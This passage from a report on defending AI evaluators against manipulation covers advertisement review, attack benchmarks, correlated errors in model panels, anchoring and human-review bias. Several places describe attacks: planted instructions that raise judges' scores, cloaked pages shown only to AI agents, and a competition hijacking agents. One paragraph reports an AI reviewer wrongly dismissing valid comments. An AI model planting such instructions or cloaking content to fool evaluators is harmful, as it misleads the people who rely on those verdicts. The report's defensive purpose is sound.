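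*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* reports that standard attacks had limited effect on a commercial evaluator on Alibaba's cloud service, but optimised attacks with long added text substantially raised the scores it gave.

Testers should hold back some submissions while developing a manipulation, then measure it on those. Otherwise, they may find wording that works only on the pages they used to develop it. They should also report what feedback they received, what they knew about the defence and how many attempts they made, since a 2% failure rate means something very different after ten attempts than after ten thousand.

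A larger group of testers can find more weaknesses. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes more than 250,000 attempts by over 400 people to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models. At least one attack succeeded against each model. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on less resistant ones, but not the reverse. An operator with little money for testing could therefore start with attacks that have worked on the more resistant models.

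A public test set loses value over time because developers may train on it, deliberately or by accident, and their models then resist its examples without resisting manipulation in general. Attackers can also read it and avoid what it covers. Passing the test therefore becomes weaker evidence each year, though failing it is still informative. Yang, Sha and colleagues address this with software that can rebuild their collection from new preprints. NIST announced a programme in July 2026 that instead keeps its test data hidden from developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The programme initially covers models that interpret images and video, not evaluators.

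### Existing benchmarks

RobustJudge, the benchmark behind *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, is the closest to the test described here. It includes 15 attacks, seven of which search for effective text. It corrects for changes in quality using imperfect automatic measures. The measure for code moved in the same direction as human judgement in 77% to 100% of cases, depending on the kind of change. RobustJudge tests answers to set tasks, such as translations and mathematics, but no advertisements, résumés or PDFs.

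The other benchmarks cover parts of the problem. RAND's software tests layout, wording and length, but has no attacker who adapts. *BabelJudge* (2026) damages answers in several languages, such as by deleting sentences or changing numbers. One of its edits repeats sentences, which makes an answer longer and worse, so an evaluator that prefers the result is rewarding length. Some of the edits rely on spaces between words and on capital letters, so an operator would probably need to adapt them to add Thai or Arabic. JudgeStressTest, a dataset released with *A Coin Flip for Safety*, collects chatbot outputs that evaluators tend to misjudge.

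*Candidate Screening Cyber Security*, a commercial test from the company LatticeFlow, is narrower but closer to real use. It adds text to applicants' documents and counts the verdicts that change in the applicant's favour. A change from "no match" to "unknown" counts as well as a change to "match", which is sensible because "unknown" may be enough to avoid automatic rejection.

### Official guidance

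Official guidance mostly treats the accuracy of AI evaluators and the security of AI agents as separate subjects. The document from the International Network, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, discusses language models as graders. It advises testers to compare a grader's verdicts with human ones on a representative sample, check the grader for bias, and consider using several graders. It also recommends worst-case statistics for assessing risk, but it excludes adversarial testing from its scope.

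NIST has published several drafts on testing AI. In January 2026, its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft on using benchmarks to measure language models and agents. In August, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* introduced another on assessing AI systems across different uses, open for comment until 6 October. Both drafts are general-purpose, and neither announcement mentions evaluators that face manipulative submissions.

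OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, released version 1.0 of its *AI Testing Guide* in November 2025, according to Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*. The guide includes a test for indirect prompt injection. The Singapore government agency IMDA has a testing kit for applications built on language models, which covers adversarial prompts and tests of individual components. An operator can borrow from these, but has to add the matched pairs, score measures and presentation-only edits itself.

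### Testing again after a change

A test result applies only to the system the operator tested. A new model, a reworded prompt, a different host or an update to the extraction software can each change how the evaluator responds. *When “Better” Prompts Hurt* (2026) gives a small example. Replacing task-specific prompts with generic rules helped Llama 3 8B follow instructions better, but lowered its pass rate from 100% to 90% on extracting information and from 93.3% to 80% on answering from supplied documents.

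The International Network recommends recording the model version, the provider and all settings for each test. It also warns that providers can change how they run a model in ways that are hard to detect from overall results. An operator that rents its model should therefore run a short test regularly rather than wait for an announced update.

A private set of 300 manipulated pages is enough to detect a large rise in an evaluator's failure rate. If the evaluator has been approving 1% of them, the operator can expect about three wrong approvals per test. An alarm set at eight wrong approvals would go off by chance in about 1% of tests, but if the failure rate rose to 5%, it would go off about 98% of the time. It would usually miss a rise from 1% to 2%, and detecting that would take a larger set. The test should also include compliant pages, because an update that stops every manipulation may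 do so by rejecting honest advertisers.

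## Independent checks on the evaluator's verdicts

Tests tell an operator roughly how often its evaluator fails, but not which of today's approvals are mistakes. Finding those takes a second assessment, which helps only to the extent that whatever misled the first doesn't also mislead the second. If P(A) is the chance that a manipulation misleads the first check, and P(B | A) is the chance that it then misleads the second as well, the share that passes both is

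P(A) × P(B | A).

If an evaluator wrongly passes 30% of the submissions that try to sway it, a second check that misses 30% of those errors lets 9% of the submissions through, while one that misses 90% lets 27% through. Both checks might do equally well on ordinary submissions. An independent check is therefore one whose errors have different causes from the evaluator's, and using another company's model doesn't guarantee that.

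### Panels of models

The cheapest second check is usually another model, or several that vote. Suppose a manipulation misleads each of three evaluators 30% of the time. If their failures are independent, it misleads a majority 21.6% of the time and all three 2.7% of the time. If they always fail on the same submissions, both figures are 30%, and the two extra evaluators add cost but no protection against the manipulation.

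Requiring all three evaluators to approve looks much safer than a majority vote, but it rejects many more good submissions. If each evaluator independently rejects 5% of good submissions, requiring unanimous approval rejects 14.3% of them, compared with 0.7% under a majority vote.

Different models' errors are far from independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend and finds that AI evaluators favour models similar to themselves.

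Models that make the same errors can lead every employer to reject the same applicants. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model to rank résumés for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of that gap reflects accurate rankings, since an applicant who is a poor match for the job should rank low with every employer.

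A common way to express the loss is the effective number of votes,

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of models and ρ the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine votes contained about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, while independent voting should have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Many of the items were ones on which people disagree too, so some of these "errors" are debatable. But *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar problem with exam-style questions, where a vote of 15 models scored 84.3% and the best single model 90.5%.

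Newer models still share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent models would. Their three votes were therefore worth about 1.4 independent votes. Frontier models shared far fewer errors with small open models (a correlation of 0.07). But the small models made more mistakes, so on one dataset a mixed panel of eleven was slightly less accurate (91.5%) than the three frontier models alone (93.3%). On a second dataset, the mixed panel did better.

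These figures all come from ordinary material, and manipulation could increase or reduce the overlap. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* reports that attacks on open models carried over to other open models 50.5% to 62.6% of the time. However, planted instructions that raised Gemini 3 Pro's scores barely changed Claude Opus 4.5's. Hossain and colleagues warn that when errors are concentrated in a few panel members, as in the second case, the measured correlation can fall even as the majority verdict gets worse. For example, an attacker can control the vote of a five-model panel if three of the models follow a planted instruction.

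An operator can estimate P(B | A) directly by giving each candidate for the second check the manipulated pages that fooled the evaluator in testing. The choice of candidate can matter a lot. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) shows results for four pairs of models. When at least one model in a pair answered wrongly, both gave the same wrong answer between 2.1% and 46.5% of the time, depending on the pair.

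The second model should also read different input from what the first model read, for instance by visiting the page again as a customer would and reading it as an image. Otherwise a cloaked page, which shows AI agents different content from what customers see, will mislead both models.

### When the second model sees the first verdict

Software often passes an earlier score to the evaluator along with the submission, which can bias an otherwise independent check. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same 20 texts with and without a record of an earlier attempt and a low score that the researchers had picked at random. Seven models scored the texts lower when they saw the record. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average score fell by 0.71 points on a 5-point scale, and its acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points.

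The same researchers also tested wrong labels, using labelled data from industry. Showing the models a wrong earlier label blocked 48% of error corrections and turned 10% of correct judgements into the wrong label. Warning the models to disregard the record helped somewhat with labels but not with scores. The earlier scores in the first test were always below the pass mark, so that test doesn't show how strongly an inflated score would pull a second model upwards. The label test is better evidence for that, because the second model adopted mistakes it would otherwise have corrected.

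A model can also anchor on its own earlier conclusions. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes an AI that assessed many review comments on a paper in one conversation. It decided that one reviewer was discussing the wrong paper, then dismissed that reviewer's later comments for the same reason, including some that were about the right paper. Starting a new conversation for each check, without the earlier verdict, prevents both problems and takes almost no extra effort.

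### When a person sees the AI verdict

Human review is a promising second check because text written to sway a model may not affect a person. But human reviewers aren't especially consistent. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) describes an experiment at NeurIPS 2021 in which two committees independently reviewed 882 papers, and each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Human review is useful mainly because its errors have different causes from the AI's. Showing the reviewer the AI's verdict first weakens this advantage, because a mistake in the verdict can then lead the reviewer to make the same one.

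*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong, so these figures don't carry over directly to practice.

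Experience may protect people better in other tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false AI findings cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable from 63% to 23%, but left very experienced readers at 63%. Each group made only 30 such readings with the AI and 30 without, which is too few to rule out an effect on the experts.

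The evidence closest to advertising review comes from a company's study of its own product. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026), staff at the company Anoki looked for faults in AI-generated video advertisements. One reviewer saw the same 60 advertisements twice, two weeks apart. This reviewer marked the advertised product as wrong in 57% of scenes when the AI's findings were on screen and in 19% when they were hidden.

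On other scenes, which people had labelled without seeing the AI's output, only about half of the AI's flags were right. But people working alone can also miss real faults, so it isn't clear which figure is closer to the truth. The study gives better evidence about where people look. When several reviewers saw the same scene, 26 of the 29 problems the AI had missed were noticed by only one of them, compared with 30 of the 260 it had flagged. A manipulated advertisement that the evaluator has approved carries no flags, so a person who relies on flags has nothing to direct them to the problem.

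Hiding the verdict also has a drawback. Without the AI's findings, the same reviewer marked 25% of scenes in the first 20 advertisements and 12% in the last 20, while the median time per review fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. These results come from one person, but they suggest that blind sessions should be short. The operator can also include advertisements known to break the rules and measure how many the reviewer catches.

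The effort of disagreeing also matters. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants made fewer corrections when they had to type in the right value, and a small bonus for the best performers made no difference. They caught 82% of garbled numbers but only 31% of errors that required applying the task's rules, which is the kind of error a misleading advertisement is likely to cause. Everyone saw AI suggestions, so the 31% may reflect difficulty more than deference. Having to type the value also discouraged needless corrections, and overall accuracy didn't suffer. It still seems wise for operators to make rejecting an advertisement as easy as approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that deference to automated advice varies with the task, the interface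 and how accountable people are.

It is better for reviewers to record their own verdict before they see the AI's. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts assessed teaching videos and an AI's ratings of them. They objected to only 44% of the errors researchers planted in the AI's output, but revised only 21% of their own ratings on those items. A reviewer who has already committed to a view can miss a mistake in the AI's verdict without adopting it.

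### Which submissions people should see

People who review only what the evaluator flags cannot catch successful manipulation, because the manipulated evaluator approves the content instead of flagging it. Frontier models in the Wharton study mentioned the planted instruction in only 1.4% of trials, so reviewers would also miss most of the failed attempts.

Other ways of choosing cases for review catch some of the remaining errors. Reviewing close decisions catches a page whose score was inflated from 6.8 to 7.3, but not one inflated from 4 to 9. Reviewing high-stakes cases works regardless of the score, as long as the platform decides what is high-stakes from facts the advertiser can't easily change. Appeals mainly correct false rejections.

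At the AI-run conference Agents4Science, human experts check only the AI reviewers' favourable verdicts. According to Li, Zhang and colleagues, three models review every paper, and papers that score above 4.0 go to the experts. An inflated score can therefore get a paper expert review but not acceptance, unless the AI reviews sway the experts, which nobody has measured. The experts never see a good paper that the models score at 4.0 or below.

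Random audits are the only way to look for failures that nobody has anticipated. They are also useful for ordinary errors, as *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) illustrates with a simulation of reviewing US food benefits. When staff reviewed only the cases that AI flagged, 21 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors if the AI flagged every detectable error, and 17 met it if the AI flagged 60% of them. When staff also carried out ordinary reviews, those numbers rose to 27 and 25.

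If 0.1% of approvals are bypasses (manipulated submissions that should have failed), reviewers would need to check about 3,000 random approvals to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, by the same reasoning as the zero-failure bound in testing. This would take about 145 hours at the 2.9 minutes per item that Anoki's reviewers typically took without AI findings.

The calculation assumes that auditors recognise every bypass they see. If they recognised only 44%, they would need to check about 6,800 approvals. Auditors who find one bypass also learn little about the total. Even three in a sample of 3,000 would be consistent with a true rate from 0.02% to 0.29%.

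An operator can find bypasses with fewer audits by sampling riskier groups more heavily. Suppose 0.1% of all approvals are bypasses, and half of those bypasses come from new accounts, which receive 5% of approvals. The bypass rate among new-account approvals is then 1%, and 300 random audits there give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The operator still needs some random audits of other groups, in case attackers learn which ones it watches most closely.

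### Evidence the submitter doesn't control

A second reader of the same submission, human or AI, can still be deceived by a persuasive lie. Evidence from outside the submission is harder to manipulate because the submitter has to change something besides the wording.

| Evidence | What it would take to fake it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Account history | months of good behaviour, or a bought account | honest newcomers have none |
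| Re-running a paper's code | code that produces the claimed result | the data may be invented |
| Checking citations | a real source that supports the claim | takes careful reading |
| Customer complaints | many false accounts | arrive late, and rivals can invent them |
| Later outcomes, such as refunds | satisfied customers | arrive after the harm |

Software can easily do some of this checking. *A Vision for the Future of an AI-Integrated Research Ecosystem* (2026) proposes that software handle tasks such as verifying references, while people judge a paper's significance. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* similarly identifies checking claims and reproducing results as the most promising uses of AI. These tasks suit an AI evaluator because a persuasive abstract can't make failing code run. But the evaluator needs to obtain the evidence itself, because the author also supplies any log of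 successful results in the submission.

Submitters' statements about their own conduct are weak evidence for the same reason, and evaluators can make them less reliable by penalizing disclosure. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* found that some AI reviewers rated a paper lower when it stated that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments. Authors who expect this have a reason to understate the AI's role.

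Complaints and refunds come too late to prevent the first sale, but a platform can use them to limit the damage. It could cap a new advertiser's spending until the first customers have had time to complain, and recheck any advertisement with unusually many refunds. These outcomes could also reveal approvals that every earlier check got wrong.

### Penalties, records and outside audit

Manipulation is tempting when failed attempts cost nothing. If an attempt succeeds with probability s and earns G, and the platform detects it with probability d and imposes a penalty F, it stops being profitable when

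d × F > s × G.

Suppose a scam succeeds 30% of the time and earns $1,000 when it does. If the platform detects 1.4% of attempts, the penalty has to exceed about $21,400 to deter a scammer who thinks only of money. If it detects 30%, a penalty just above $1,000 is enough. Better detection therefore lets the platform use moderate penalties, which matters because it will sometimes punish the wrong person, such as a seller whose rival planted the text.

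Penalties also have to fall on the person responsible. Identity checks help, though people can borrow or buy identities. Whoever uses the evaluator can be held accountable too. ICML holds reviewers responsible for everything in their reviews, whatever AI tools they used, and treats invented content as a disciplinary matter. That gives reviewers a reason to check a chatbot's claims before repeating them.

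When an audit finds a bypass, staff can search the records of old approvals for the same technique and reassess the matches. For each decision, the platform can keep the original file, the rendered page, the text the model received, the versions of the model and criteria, the verdict, and the name of anyone who overruled it. Without the original file, staff can't tell whether the advertiser deceived the evaluator or changed the page afterwards.

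The operator's own figures may still make it look better than it is, as Google's 99% shows. An outside auditor can draw a random sample of approvals, have people assess them without seeing the verdicts, and submit test advertisements. Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to undergo an independent audit at least once a year, at their own expense. An audit of legal compliance doesn't necessarily include such tests, so the platform or regulator would have to ask for them.

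### An allocation for the advertisement reviewer

The platform in the earlier example receives 1,000,000 advertisements, of which 20,000 break the rules. In the worst case, where every violator manipulates the content, its evaluator approves 6,280 of the 20,000. The platform can't afford to have people read everything, so it divides the advertisements by risk, using facts it can verify. The numbers in each group are invented.

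| Group | Advertisements | Violations | What happens after the evaluator approves | Violations that still pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary product, established advertiser | 850,000 | 2,000 | runs automatically | 628 |
| Ordinary product, new account or recently changed page | 130,000 | 13,000 | second AI check; a person settles disagreements | 2,123 |
| Health or financial product | 20,000 | 5,000 | a person decides | 314 |
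| All | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | | 3,065 |

The second check uses a different model, which fetches the page again without access to the first verdict. The table assumes that this model misses 40% of the violations that got past the first model and flags 2% of compliant advertisements, and that people catch 80% of the violations they see. Together the checks halve the number of violations that pass.

The second model's 40% miss rate on violations that fooled the first matters most. If it missed all of them, 5,024 violations would pass in total, and if it missed only 10%, 2,085 would. The platform should therefore look for a second check that fails on different pages from the first before hiring more reviewers.

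Sending disagreements to a person also protects honest advertisers. The second model flags about 2,300 compliant advertisements, which would be rejected automatically if approval had to be unanimous. If human reviewers wrongly reject 5% of the compliant advertisements sent to them from the second and third groups, they add about 860 false rejections to the evaluator's 9,800. Those advertisers can appeal to someone who hasn't seen the case before.

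The platform also audits 5,000 random approvals from the first group and 1,000 that passed both AI checks in the second. If auditors catch 80% of violations, the first audit has about a 95% chance of finding at least one, and the second should find about 11. In total, people assess about 27,200 advertisements before any appeals, or 2.7% of the million. At 2.9 minutes each, that takes about 1,300 hours, though a landing page may take longer to check than a 15-second video.

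Scammers will try to get into the first group, for instance by buying old accounts, and the platform is most likely to notice through its audit of that group. If the audit starts finding ten violations instead of about three, the platform can move the affected kinds of account into the second group. The dietary supplement is a health product, so a person opens its landing page, reads the dosage study and decides before seeing the evaluator's verdict.
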